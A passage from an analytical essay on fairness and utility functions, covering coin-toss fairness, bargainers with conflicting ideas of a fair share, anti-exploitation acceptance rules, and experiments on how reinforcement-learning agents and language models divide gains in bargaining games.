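Machina's example raises a further difficulty. Suppose the mother tosses the coin and it lands heads, so Ann should get the treat. Ben reminds his mother that she preferred tossing a coin to giving Ann the treat, and asks her to toss again. If her preferences haven't changed, it seems she should agree, and do the same after every toss, so that she would never give the treat to anyone.

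Bradley and Stefánsson answer that a second toss would make the chances unequal. If the mother would have given Ben the treat on tails but tosses again on heads, Ben's overall chance is ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾, and Ann's is ¼. A mother who wants equal chances therefore has a reason to stop after the first toss. This answer works only if she would have accepted tails. If she had planned to toss again whichever way the first toss landed, both children would still have even chances. Another answer is that the treat belongs to Ann once the coin has landed heads, so Ben no longer has a claim to it. Bradley and Stefánsson consider this answer compatible with theirs.

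In a harder version with three children, the mother can give the whole treat to Carl or toss a coin between Ann and Ben, but the winner of the toss gets only 0.95 of the treat. If she values chances at their square roots, Ann's and Ben's half chances each count as about 0.71, so the toss is worth 2 × 0.71 × 0.95, or about 1.34, compared with 1 for giving the treat to Carl. But once Ann wins the toss, the mother has to choose between giving Ann 0.95 of a treat and giving Carl a whole one. If only the treat matters at that point, she gives it to Carl and abandons her plan.

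Economists call this dynamic inconsistency, and many take it as evidence that preferences violating independence are irrational. A mother who foresees her change of mind would give Carl the treat at the start, so she would never act on her preference for equal chances. Bradley and Stefánsson find this too pessimistic, since people regularly toss coins and stick to the result. They suggest that having a chance benefits Ann and Ben however the coin lands, and that the mother would destroy this benefit if she gave the treat to Carl after all, so keeping to the plan is still her best option after the toss.

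If outcomes include only who gets the treat, the mother's choice after the toss depends on chances that no longer exist, which violates the principle that a rational choice depends only on what can still happen. Her choice satisfies the principle if outcomes also include the chances, but then her utility function is no longer over narrow outcomes. Harsanyi's defenders can also question whether having a chance at the treat benefits a child who loses. Ben has no treat after losing, and it isn't obvious that having had a half chance of one leaves him any better off than a child who never had a chance.

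Valuing equal chances also affects when the mother wants information. She has to decide which child gets heads before she sees how the coin landed, because afterwards she would just be choosing a child. She should therefore refuse to look at the coin too early, whereas someone who maximizes expected utility over narrow outcomes never has a reason to refuse such free information. Bradley and Stefánsson accept this consequence and do not consider it irrational, because learning the result too soon would take away her means of treating the children equally.

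## Two bargainers who disagree about what is fair

A coin toss settles a dispute between two children who accept that their claims are equal, but people often think their own claim is stronger. Suppose Ann and Ben have earned 100 units from a joint project. Each sincerely believes that they did more of the work and that their fair share is 60 units. Their claims add up to 120, so at least one must accept less than they think is fair, or both get nothing.

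Dacyn, who had argued that fairness lies outside the utility function, discusses this dispute in a second post. Ann and Ben each need a view about the right division and a way to deal with someone who disagrees. Dacyn doubts that this second-order fairness fits cleanly into either a person's utility function or their decision procedure.

### How often people disagree

In most ultimatum and dictator games, the experimenter supplies the money, so neither player has a special claim to it and an even split is the obvious fair division. In *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, Cappelen, Hole and colleagues (2007) had players produce the money first. They gave 96 students at a Norwegian business school 300 kroner each, about $50, to invest in two games. A random draw determined whether a student's investments would double or quadruple. In each game, two students learned what both had invested and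 produced, and each proposed a division of the total. One of the two proposals took effect at random, and neither student could reject it.

Suppose Ann invests 200 kroner at the high rate and produces 800, while Ben invests 100 at the low rate and produces 200. The table shows how they would divide the 1,000 kroner under three ideals of fairness. The last column gives the estimated share of students who held each ideal.

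| Ideal | Fair division | Ann's fair amount | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | equal amounts | 500 | 43.5% |
| Liberal egalitarian | in proportion to investment, which people control | 667 | 38.1% |
| Libertarian | everyone keeps what they produced | 800 | 18.4% |

These shares are estimates from a model in which each student weighs money against one of the three ideals. Cappelen and colleagues couldn't classify individual students, because 75 of the 96 offered less than any of the ideals required. They inferred the shares from how offers varied with investments and rates of return.

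If we pair people at random from a group with these proportions, 63 percent of pairs hold different ideals. In the example, only half of those pairs, or about 32 percent of all pairs, would claim more than the total and so have a dispute. If Ann is a libertarian and Ben a strict egalitarian, she claims 800 and he claims 500. If their ideals are swapped, she claims 500 and he claims 200, which leaves 300 unclaimed. Disputes are probably more common outside the laboratory, where people tend to favour ideas of fairness that benefit them. Ann and Ben also disagree about who did more work, whereas the students knew exactly what each had invested.

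The disagreement extends beyond Norwegian students. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. Views of fairness varied considerably between countries, mainly because people disagreed about whether inequality caused by luck is fair. The list of ideals may also be too short. Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2026) found that many MBA students at an Ivy League university fit none of the standard types and held a weaker version of the view that rewards should follow merit.

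### Putting the dispute into the utility functions

Birkeland and Tungodden, in *Fairness motivation in bargaining*, model bargainers who disagree in this way. If a person receives a share *x* of the total and thinks that *s* would be fair, their utility is

*x* − β(*x* − *s*)²,

where β measures how much they care about fairness. Failing to agree is worth 0. Unlike in the Fehr–Schmidt function, the fair share need not be one half, and doubling the distance from it quadruples the loss.

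Suppose Ann and Ben each have an *s* of 0.6 and a β of 8. This β is realistic, since two earlier studies imply averages of 6.0 and 7.7. An even split is then worth 0.5 − 8 × 0.1² = 0.42 to each, so both prefer it to nothing. Each would accept any share between about 38 and 94 percent. There is an upper limit because people in this model also dislike getting far more than they think is fair. Ann and Ben would reject an even split only if β were above 50, so in this model two people who each think 60 percent is their fair share should almost always reach an agreement.

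Larger disagreements can end in conflict. Birkeland and Tungodden give an example in which one person thinks their fair share is 80 percent and the other thinks theirs is 75 percent. If both have a β of 8, the first needs at least 54 percent and the second at least 50, so they can't agree. Two people who wanted only money would have accepted any of the divisions that these two reject. Birkeland and Tungodden also prove that no agreement is possible when what two people consider their fair shares add up to more than the total and both care enough about fairness.

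But if the two bargainers agree on which division is fair, they can always reach a deal, because both prefer that division to nothing, however much they care about fairness. Suppose both think the first person should get 25 percent, and both have a β of 8. They would then accept any division that gives the first person between 12.5 and 50 percent.

In an experiment by Birkeland, pairs of people typed text for pay, at a high or low price per word set by chance. They then took turns proposing how to divide their joint earnings, which shrank by 4 percent with each round. All 15 pairs with the same output and price divided the money equally. Among the 97 pairs that differed in output or price, 51 percent agreed on an unequal division. Bargaining lasted more than five rounds in 22 of these 97 pairs, compared with 1 of the 15. Differences in output or price thus seem to make agreement slower, though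 the comparison group of 15 pairs is small.

The model keeps fairness inside the utility function, but the function has to range over wide outcomes. The same person may think half the money is a fair share when both people typed the same amount, and 80 percent is fair when they did most of the typing themselves. The final payments don't show how much each person typed.

The table below uses Nash's rule, which maximizes the product of the two players' gains, to show how the division depends on what the players think they deserve. Ben always thinks 60 percent is his fair share, and β is 8 for anyone who cares about fairness.

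| Ann's view | Ann's share | Ben's share |
|---|---|---|
| She wants only money | 42% | 58% |
| She thinks 60% is her fair share | 50% | 50% |
| She thinks 80% is her fair share | 58% | 42% |
| She thinks 90% is her fair share | no agreement | no agreement |

In the first row Ben gets nearly everything he considers fair. Birkeland (2011) notes this advantage of a fair-minded person over a selfish one, using an earlier version of the model. Ann does better the larger the share she considers fair, until it is so large that no agreement is possible. The calculation assumes that Ann and Ben know each other's utility functions. If Ben has to take Ann's word for what she thinks is fair, she can gain by exaggerating.

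### Accepting unfair offers just rarely enough

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), Yudkowsky looked for a way to compromise with honest people without rewarding those who exaggerate. His principle is to accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would under the bargain one considers fair.

Yudkowsky's example is a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma between two programs that can read each other's code. Each program gets 12 if both cooperate in every round and 8 if both defect in every round. If a program accepts anything better than 8, others will offer it a deal worth 9 to it and 14 to them. Yudkowsky thinks it should refuse that deal. But it can safely accept a deal worth 10 to it and 11 to the other program, because the other program would have got 12 if both had cooperated in every round.

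Arbital's *Ultimatum Game*, a web page that Yudkowsky last edited in 2016, turns this principle into a rule for responders. A responder who thinks an even split of $10 is fair accepts any offer of at least $5, and accepts a lower offer of *q* dollars with probability

(5 / (10 − *q*))^1.01.

If the exponent were exactly 1, the proposer would get $5 on average from every low offer. The extra 0.01 makes low offers slightly worse for the proposer than a fair one.

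Suppose Ann offers Ben 40 of the 100 units and keeps 60. Ben thinks her fair share is 40. She would get 20 units more than he thinks is fair if he always accepted, but both would get nothing over a modest disagreement if he always refused. Under the rule, he accepts with probability just under 40/60, or two thirds. Ann then gets just under 60 × 2/3 = 40 units on average, so she gains nothing by offering him less than 60. If she offered only 30, he would accept with probability just under 40/70, or 57 percent.

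Real responders are much harsher. The last two columns of the table use acceptance rates that Arbital reports from one experiment with $10.

| Offer | Acceptance under the rule | Proposer's average under the rule | Actual acceptance | Proposer's actual average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.99 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.98 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 62% | $4.98 | 27% | $2.16 |
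| $1 | 55% | $4.97 | 20% | $1.80 |

People follow the rule fairly closely when offered $4, but when offered less, they make the proposer lose far more money than they would need to if they only wanted to make low offers unprofitable.

When both sides are sincere, the rule wastes a large share of what they could divide. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Ann or Ben proposes, and the proposer keeps 60 units and offers the responder 40. The responder accepts two thirds of the time, so the proposer averages 60 × 2/3, or 40, and the responder averages 40 × 2/3, or about 27. A third of their attempts end with nothing, so before the toss each can expect about 33 units.

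In the solution from Dacyn's second post, Ann and Ben randomize so that they fail to agree 20 percent of the time. Each then gets 40 units on average, which is what the other considers fair for them. Stuart Armstrong, another researcher, had proposed the same solution in the comments on Yudkowsky's 2013 post.

Ann and Ben can also get almost 40 each under Yudkowsky's rule if the proposer randomizes too, as Arbital suggests for a proposer who faces an excessive demand. Suppose Ann offers Ben 60 units with probability 0.4 and 40 units otherwise. She averages about 40 from either offer. Ben averages 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 27, or about 40. They fail to agree in 20 percent of cases (0.6 × 1/3), the same rate as in Dacyn's proposal.

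A proposer who wanted only units and knew the responder's view would offer 60. If both Ann and Ben did this, each would average 50 and they would waste nothing. But a responder who claimed 70 would then get 70, so responders would again gain by exaggerating.

Readers of the 2013 post pointed out that the 40/40 solution has its own weakness. Ann's claim affects only what Ben gets. If she claims 80 instead of 60, she still gets 40, but Ben's average falls to 20. She neither gains nor loses by exaggerating, so even slight spite could lead her to do it. Yudkowsky's rule prevents this by lowering the exaggerator's own average. If Ben claims 70 and Ann offers 40, he has to refuse half the time, and his average falls from 27 to 20. Harsher penalties protect better against exaggeration but waste more when people honestly disagree. The same trade-off arises for separately trained AI agents.

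### Fair sets and the ROSE value

*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) gives a formal version of Yudkowsky's idea. Each player has a utility function and a fair set, which contains the outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited. The players choose an outcome that is Pareto-optimal among those in everyone's fair set.

Two players' fair sets might have no outcome in common unless the sets meet certain conditions. Whatever the others do, each player must have some way to respond without being exploited. The responses that achieve this must form a convex set, so that any mixture of acceptable responses is also acceptable. They also must not change abruptly as the others' actions change. A standard fixed-point theorem then guarantees that the fair sets overlap.

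In one example, two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma each think that they should cooperate 90 percent of the time while the other always cooperates. This would give them utilities of 1.1 and 0.8, compared with 1 each if both always cooperated. For every unit by which a player falls short of 1.1, that player requires the other to fall 0.1 below 0.8. If both end up with the same utility *u*, then

*u* = 0.8 − 0.1 × (1.1 − *u*),

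so *u* is about 0.77. Both players cooperate about 77 percent of the time, and each loses about a quarter of what full cooperation would have given them.

Under the same kind of penalty, Ann and Ben each allow the other 40 units, minus a tenth of a unit for every unit by which their own share falls short of 60. They then each get 37.8 units. With a penalty of one hundredth they each get 39.8, and with no penalty they each get 40, as Dacyn proposed. A small penalty is therefore enough to discourage exaggeration while reducing each share only slightly, provided the players can coordinate on a joint plan.

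Fair sets don't always determine the outcome. In another example, one player considers any outcome fair if that player always cooperates in it. The other player may then cooperate as often as they like. More cooperation from the second player always helps the first and hurts the second, so every level is Pareto-optimal among the mutually fair outcomes. *Cooperative Oracles* leaves the choice among these levels arbitrary.

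Yudkowsky's rule and fair sets both take each player's view of fairness as given. The ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value, proposed in 2022, instead derives a division from the game itself. An imaginary random draw decides which player has the initiative. That player takes as much as possible while leaving the other just enough to go along, and the ROSE value averages the results over the two orders. If Ann has the initiative, she takes practically all 100 units, and if Ben has it, he does, so each averages 50.

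This method also gives some protection against threats. If Ann acquires a button that destroys some of Ben's gains whatever he does, the ROSE value stays the same, so she has no reason to acquire it. Threats that harm Ben only if he makes particular choices can still benefit her.

Another way to reach the ROSE value starts from Yudkowsky's idea. Each player limits the other to what the other would get without the initiative, and then they share equally whatever these limits would waste. If Ann and Ben did this with their sincere claims, they would limit each other to 40 and split the 20 wasted units, ending with 50 each. But if Ann claimed 80, she would limit Ben to 20 while he still allowed her 40. Splitting the remaining 40 equally would then give her 60 and him 40, so she would gain by exaggerating. Sharing the waste is safe in the ROSE value only because the limits come from the game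 and not from the players' opinions.

The ROSE value therefore avoids Ann and Ben's disagreement more than it resolves it. If Ann believes she did most of the work, a calculation that ignores who did the work gives her no reason to think 50 is fair. Also, some bargaining problems in which the players can't pay each other money have several ROSE points, so the players would have to bargain over which one to use.

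### Good strategy or part of what people value?

Ben believes he deserves 60, and he also wants to keep people with more biased views from taking advantage of him. Dacyn calls the second concern meta-fairness or inexploitability. Dacyn accepts that the two concerns differ, but doubts there is a principled way to assign one to a utility function and the other to a decision procedure.

Inexploitability is hard to write into a utility function over narrow outcomes. Someone who maximizes expected utility accepts an offer if accepting is better than rejecting, and randomizes only when both are equally good. Suppose Ben has a Fehr–Schmidt function with an α of 2. An offer of 40 is worth 40 − 2 × 20 = 0 to him, so he is indifferent and can accept it two thirds of the time. But an offer of 30 is worth 30 − 2 × 40 = −50, so he would always reject it, whereas Yudkowsky's rule has him accept it 57 percent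 of the time. To follow the rule at every offer, he would have to find every unfair division as good as rejecting it, and even then he would have no reason to choose the rule's probabilities.

A wide outcome could include whether Ann profited from her view of fairness, but Dacyn argues that to know this, Ben has to compare the Ann who thinks she deserves 60 with a possible Ann who thinks she deserves 50. The two Anns have different utility functions, and nothing in utility theory puts them on a common scale. Ben can still count how many units each would take, but then he needs the concept of a resource, which a utility function doesn't supply. Counting is much harder when people barter a book for a pen than when they bargain over money.

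This difficulty is smaller if Ben is worried about lying. If Ann thinks 50 is fair but says 60, she has one true utility function. Ben can ask whether the lie leaves her better off by that function, without comparing two people. Economists ask the same question when they test whether a bargaining rule rewards people for misreporting their preferences. Dacyn's point is stronger when Ann is sincere, because a different view of fairness would then give her different preferences. Ben may still want to avoid rewarding views like hers, since views that bring people more money may spread. But whether they spread is a fact about the world, and Ben can have beliefs about it without valuing inexploitability for its own sake.

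Inexploitability might instead be a property of the decision procedure. Suppose Ben wants only units. If he decides after seeing Ann's offer of 40, he accepts it. To justify refusing a third of the time, he has to choose a policy for all offers at once and take into account that Ann may have predicted it. Arbital uses the name "logical decision theory" for theories in which this is the right way to choose. Two people with the same utility function can therefore respond differently to the same offer if they use different decision procedures.

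But changing the decision procedure doesn't by itself produce Yudkowsky's rule. If Ann wants only units and can predict Ben perfectly, Ben's most profitable policy is to refuse anything below 99. Arbital argues that Ann should avoid being someone who gives in to such a policy, but concedes that nobody has derived a solution for two such players from first principles. The rule takes the fair amount as an input, and maximization doesn't determine that amount.

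A defender of utility functions can reply that Ben refuses some unfair offers only because it is good strategy, since others would otherwise take advantage of him. His utility function can leave this strategy out, just as a chess player's desire to win need not include a preference for any particular opening.

How harsh Ben's policy should be does depend on how other people behave, as one would expect of a tactic. In an example from Arbital, most responders accept $3 out of $10 70 percent of the time, so a proposer who offers them $3 earns $4.90 on average. A few more lenient responders accept it 90 percent of the time, which raises the proposer's average to $6.30. If proposers can't tell the two types apart, and more than one responder in 14 is lenient, offering $3 earns more on average than the $5 from a fair offer. The stricter responders then have a reason to become harsher, even though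 they want the same things as before.

The reply also suggests how to separate fairness from self-protection, which Dacyn considers entangled. Nobody can exploit the dictator in a dictator game, because the other player has no move to make. So when students in Cappelen and colleagues' experiment gave money away according to their ideals, they were showing what they thought was fair, not protecting themselves. For responders, the closest test is an anonymous ultimatum game played only once, although their refusals may still be habits from everyday life.

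But a good strategy for Ann depends on Ben's strategy. She may want to settle their dispute with 40 units each, while he insists on a harsher penalty and an onlooker recommends splitting the disputed 20 units evenly. If they disagree about the method, they face another bargaining problem, and they could disagree about how to settle that one too. Dacyn therefore has good reason to doubt that meta-fairness is a simpler concept than fairness. Ann and Ben's utility functions don't determine which method they use, but a shared expectation that neither of them values could settle the choice, as it could in the demand game.

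## Separately trained AI agents that must share a gain

Researchers can only estimate what human bargainers want, so a defender of the classical view can always suggest that an unmeasured preference determined how they divided the gain. Reinforcement learning largely removes this doubt. A designer writes a reward function, which gives an artificial agent a number after each move. The agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, so the designer knows exactly what it is trained to maximize. If agents with the same reward function divide the gain differently, something other than that function caused the difference.

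Stastny and colleagues trained such agents in 2021 because they worried that two companies might each train a negotiating program, then deploy the programs without agreeing on how to share the gains.

### Partners and strangers

One of their two bargaining games is played over repeated rounds. In each round, both agents pick X or Y at the same time. If both pick X, one agent gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both pick Y, each gets 2. If the picks differ, both get nothing, so neither has a reason to cheat.

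In the other game, a red agent and a blue agent move around a grid collecting coins. They can collect a "cooperation coin" only by stepping on it together, and one agent benefits more from it than the other. Only the agent of the matching colour can take a "disagreement coin". The agents get the largest total by always collecting cooperation coins. A more equal arrangement lets the agent that benefits less occasionally take a disagreement coin without being punished.

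The agents learned by one of two methods. In learning with opponent-learning awareness, or LOLA, each agent adjusts its strategy by taking into account how the change will affect what the other agent learns. LOLA includes no rule about fairness. The other method is a form of tit-for-tat in which the designer supplies a welfare function, a formula that scores results for both agents together. The agent learns one strategy that maximizes this score and another that punishes its opponent, which it uses when the opponent seems to be cheating. Stastny and colleagues used two welfare functions, the sum of the agents' rewards and that sum minus a penalty for inequality.

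They then tested each agent with its training partner and with agents from other training runs. They scored each pair by whichever welfare function rated its result higher, so a pair could do well by either standard. For comparison, they ran the same tests on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and on a coin game with only one obvious way to cooperate.

In the comparison games, agents generally cooperated with strangers too. In the bargaining games, they did slightly worse with strangers who followed the same welfare function, and much worse with strangers who followed a different one.

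The LOLA agents in the game with X and Y are the most informative. Every pair had the same rewards and learned by the same method, but some pairs settled on X and others on Y. Agents did well with their training partners but often failed to coordinate with agents from other pairs. They resemble the students whom Roth and Schoumaker steered towards different divisions, except that we know the agents' goals were the same. An accident of training settled the division, and no agent had any goal besides its own reward. This is a counterexample to Dacyn's premise that whatever settles a bargain must be a value.

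Giving agents a welfare function didn't always determine which convention they adopted, either. Some agents trained to maximize the sum of rewards settled on Y instead of X, and Stastny and colleagues discarded those runs.

### Agents that can switch norms

The tit-for-tat agents handled disagreement badly. In the game with X and Y, they had no response to an opponent who kept picking the other option. In the coin game, they sometimes took an opponent's different idea of fairness for cheating and punished it. Stastny and colleagues therefore designed a norm-adaptive agent, which can follow more than one norm. It works as follows:

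1. The designer gives the agent a set of welfare functions.
2. The agent picks one of them, at random or by preference, and plays the strategy that maximizes it.
3. If the opponent seems to be following a different welfare function, the agent picks again from its own set.
4. If the opponent seems to be cheating, the agent punishes it.

In the game with X and Y, these agents came close to a Pareto-optimal result whenever their two sets of welfare functions overlapped, and failed only when they didn't. It helped even if only one side was flexible. In one set of pairings in the coin game, agents that followed only the sum of rewards scored 0.82 out of 1 with others of the same kind, 0.12 with agents that followed only the inequality-averse function, and 0.69 with agents that could follow either.

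But an inflexible opponent can exploit a flexible agent. Suppose Ann's designer can let her agent accept both X and Y or make it insist on X, and Ben's designer can let his accept both or make it insist on Y. The table gives the rewards per round for Ann's and Ben's agents once they have stopped searching. If both agents are flexible and pick at random, they are equally likely to end up at X or Y.

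| | Ben's agent insists on Y | Ben's agent allows both |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's agent insists on X | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Ann's agent allows both | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If Ben's designer allows both X and Y, Ann's designer does better by insisting on X. If Ann's designer allows both, Ben's designer does better by insisting on Y. It is therefore not a Nash equilibrium for both designers to be flexible. In each of the two equilibria in the table, one designer insists and the other gives way. The designers rank these equilibria in opposite orders, so they face the same selection problem as their agents.

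Stastny and colleagues show that this trade-off is hard to avoid. Suppose Ann's agent plays its part of an equilibrium that leads to X, while Ben's plays its part of one that leads to Y. Ann's agent can't average more than 2. If it did, it could gain by departing from the Y equilibrium, which would then not be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, Ben's agent can't average more than 1. Agents that do better than this with strangers must use strategies that others can exploit.

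The experiments also made agreement easier than it would be for real companies. The designers wrote the list of welfare functions by hand, and each agent knew the other's rewards. A company that expects to bargain has reasons to conceal its agent's rewards.

### What language models offer and refuse

Companies increasingly use language models as negotiating agents. These models are a less clean test, because no designer has written down a utility function that covers everything they do. An experimenter can state the payoffs in the prompt, but the model's behavior also depends on habits it learned from its training text and later training.

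In the ultimatum game, those habits usually produce generous offers. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50 percent of the sum, close to what people offer, while OpenAI's newest models in the study offered less.

Models seem to make more equal offers than people and reject fewer unfair ones, according to a comparison of earlier studies in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026). One of those studies found that models with stronger reasoning came closer to the theoretical solution than to human behaviour. In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025) found that Gemma-7B, a small Google model, offered nearly half and accepted almost any positive amount.

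The setting affects the results, though. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) gave models human profiles and had 300 pairs play ten rounds. The average offer fell from 40 percent to 27 percent. Rejections peaked at 19 percent in the seventh round, then fell to about 2 percent.

### Whether wording changes the result

Emotional prompts can change a model's reply to the same offer. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most models rejected more offers after prompts meant to induce sadness or disgust. People who feel sad or disgusted also reject more offers, so the models may be reproducing a pattern described in published psychology research.

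Most of the other evidence on wording comes from games about shared resources. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026), the same model could strongly favour a suggested default under one wording and almost never choose it after a trivial rephrasing. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) changed what information the agents received. The agents learned to cooperate when they could see each other's actions, but played erratically when they saw only the total, even though the total was all they needed to work out their payoffs.

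Rewording a game doesn't always change how a model plays it. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) retold a contribution game as a story about a community project, and one model's average contribution went from 18.7 to 18.8 of 20 tokens. The 18.8 figure comes from a single run.

A bargaining game in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) shows that an instruction about goals may have little effect. Two players each assign every disk on a board to themselves or to the other. If they agree about a disk, the chosen player gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of its value. A game with three disks has eight equilibria. Paired with recorded human choices, OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B did about as well as a simple program that gives each disk to the nearer player. Prompting the model to play greedily lowered its average payoff slightly,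 from 28.5 to 27.3.

### Whether models from different developers agree

Language models from different developers clash less than the 2021 agents did. In Affonso's demand games, models playing against each other demanded between 32 and 51 percent of the sum on average, depending on the model. Two models at the top of that range would together demand 102 percent, just over the limit, while two at the bottom would leave 36 percent unclaimed. Individual games may have gone differently, but leaving part of the sum unclaimed seems a larger danger than demanding too much.

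The likely reason is that the models learned from much the same text, in which an even split is the usual way to divide money fairly. They already share a focal point, whereas each pair of LOLA agents had to develop its own. Models from the same family have even more in common, and Aharon and colleagues found that they coordinate better than models from different families. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports that older models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 generally made more deals with models in their own series.

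*GT-HarmBench* (2026) measured how often models chose the actions that were best for both players together. The rate was 6 points lower on average when a model played a different model than when it played a copy of itself, and the most cooperative models bore most of the loss.

Models still reach deals when an even split isn't obvious, but the terms vary widely. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), one model as buyer and another as seller negotiated a price without knowing each other's valuations. As a seller, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took 72.6 percent of the gain and reached a deal in 91.7 percent of its negotiations, the lowest rate of any seller. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded the most of any buyer and kept 24.3 percent of the gain.

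Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, studied negotiations over several issues at once. When agents learned what their partner wanted, they described it accurately in their reasoning but didn't reliably get better terms. The experimenters had set each side's utilities for the issues, but the final agreements depended heavily on the opening proposals, not on those utilities.

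Many of the agreements were also poor. In *From Chats to Markets* (2026), agents running on Claude reached a roughly Pareto-optimal contract 21.2 percent of the time, compared with 14.5 percent for agents running on GPT-5.4. Only about 8 percent of either model's results were both efficient and fairly even. Asking for fairness may help agents agree without making their agreements efficient. *Sharing the Road* (2026) had agents bargain over road space for automated and human-driven vehicles. Agents with fairness among their goals seemed to agree more easily but left some of the space unused.

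Developers have since replaced most of these models, and bargaining behavior can change quickly between versions. Affonso found that the cooperation rate of OpenAI's smallest models fell from 50.3 percent to 1.5 percent over a few generations, while Google's rose. The most advanced models in that study played only against fixed strategies, once per combination, so their figures are less certain.

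### What a system could learn by watching people bargain

In *Conceptual problems with utility functions*, Dacyn criticizes one plan for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values. The plan is to learn those values as a function that rates states of the world, then have a neutral rational agent maximize it. Dacyn objects that values are partly a feature of how people decide.

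A system could watch people choose, infer the reward function that best explains their choices, and then act on it. If it saw enough responders in ultimatum games refuse 8–2 offers, and knew what the proposers could have offered instead, it could learn that people will give up money to reject an offer they consider unkind.

Demand games would be harder to interpret. In the town where elders get 7 of 10 coins, Ben names 3 whenever he meets an older player. If the system treated this as a free choice among the eleven divisions, it would infer that Ben likes 7–3 best. Acting for him in a town where everyone splits evenly, it would name 3, and he would get 3 coins instead of 5.

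A better system would account for Ben's expectations and infer that he simply wants coins, but it would still have to learn what people in each town expect before it could bargain for him.

It could also misread deliberate randomness. Under Yudkowsky's rule, Ben sometimes accepts and sometimes refuses the same unfair offer. A system that assumes people usually pick the better option, with occasional slips, would conclude that Ben is close to indifferent. It would miss that he refuses in order to keep Ann from profiting by low offers.

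Different goals can also produce the same behaviour for a long time. In the ninth round of Affonso's ten-round cooperation games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56 percent of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 54 percent. In the last round, when the opponent could no longer retaliate, Claude cooperated 57 percent of the time and Gemini never did. An observer who saw only the first nine rounds could have inferred the same reward function for both. Affonso suggests that Claude may treat cooperation as an end in itself, but notes that it may just not reason backwards from the last round.

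Comparing only results can also miss a difference in norms. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), agents running on GPT-4o gained about as much as people did, but they made concessions to get their proposals accepted, while the people tended to look for fair exchanges.

Fitting a function to behaviour can mislead even when the behaviour is simple. Corazzini and colleagues estimated that Gemma-7B has a Fehr–Schmidt α of 0.454 and a larger β of 0.542, the reverse of the human order. A player with that α should refuse any offer below 24 percent of the sum. But Gemma accepted almost any positive offer, and a player who accepts 1 coin out of 10 must have an α of at most 0.125. The small sums may have distorted the estimate. They ranged from 2 to 10 coins, and the smallest positive offer from 2 coins is already half.

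AI models still make imprecise predictions of people's choices in one game from their behaviour in others. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), GPT-4.1 had an average error of 15.4 for both offers and replies in the ultimatum game. The much newer GPT-5.6 Sol had an error of 14.1 for both, only 8 percent lower. The models may be using the information badly, or people's behaviour in other games may not reveal much about how they bargain.

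### Learning the norm separately or as part of the reward

These failures don't show that a system can't learn norms. The norm-adaptive agents represent norms separately from rewards. One part of the program represents each player's rewards, another lists the welfare functions the agent may follow, and a third decides when to switch between them. A system could similarly infer what Ben wants from his private choices and learn the local way of dividing gains by watching his neighbours. Aharon and colleagues offer some support for this. Prompting models to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans raised several models' coordination scores to human levels or above, without changing the payoffs.

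*Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) goes further and argues that a program needs a separate component to constrain its decisions as it makes them, because training signals alone can't reliably make agents respect norms. The paper cites one study in which training agents to maximize reward destroyed the balance between two negotiators, and another in which a different training schedule restored nearly equal results. These studies show that the choice of training matters, but they don't show that training alone can't work.

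A richer reward function could instead include the norm. In *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence* (2024), Capraro, Di Paolo and colleagues tested a version of the proposal to make utility depend on how actions are described. They collected 61 sets of instructions for dictator games and had GPT-4 rate how positively people would regard keeping everything, giving half and giving it all away. The ratings helped to explain how much people gave, beyond what the payoffs explained.

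Bicchieri's function shows how to combine the two approaches. A system could learn from Ben how much he cares about a norm and from his town what share the norm gives him, then update the share when he moves. If Ben doesn't care about the norm at all, his reward function can leave it out, but to bargain for him the system still needs to know how people divide gains where he lives.

Dacyn is therefore right that a reward function and a maximizer are not enough for bargaining. Once a designer gives the maximizer a set of acceptable norms and a rule for switching between them, it is not neutral, because people disagree about which norms belong in the set. But a system can learn the missing part, much of which may be knowledge of what other people expect.

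A system that has learned the local norm still needs information about what Ben thinks of it. He may accept 3 coins because he respects his elders, or because he sees no way to get more. If he resents the custom, he may want the system to press for an even split whenever that could succeed. The system could not learn this from watching him accept 3 coins, however many elders he dealt with.

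## Describing outcomes so that they include the norm

A utility function can represent Ben's respect for his elders, or his resentment of the custom that favours them, if its outcomes include the custom as well as the coins. A defender of the classical view can treat rejected offers, lottery tickets and coin tosses the same way. When someone's choices don't fit a utility function over narrowly described outcomes, the defender can redescribe the outcomes until the choices fit. If this is always legitimate, no bargaining experiment can show that a utility function leaves out something people value. The claim that it leaves nothing out may then have very little content, because no experiment could refute it.

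### Where the defence comes from

Sen's 1997 article distinguishes culmination outcomes, which are final results alone, from comprehensive outcomes, which also include the process that led to them. These correspond to narrow and wide outcomes. One of Sen's examples is a garden-party guest who would be delighted if the host led her to the most comfortable chair but won't rush to take it herself. No single ranking fits both attitudes if an outcome is only who sits where, but one does if the outcome also includes who chose the seat.

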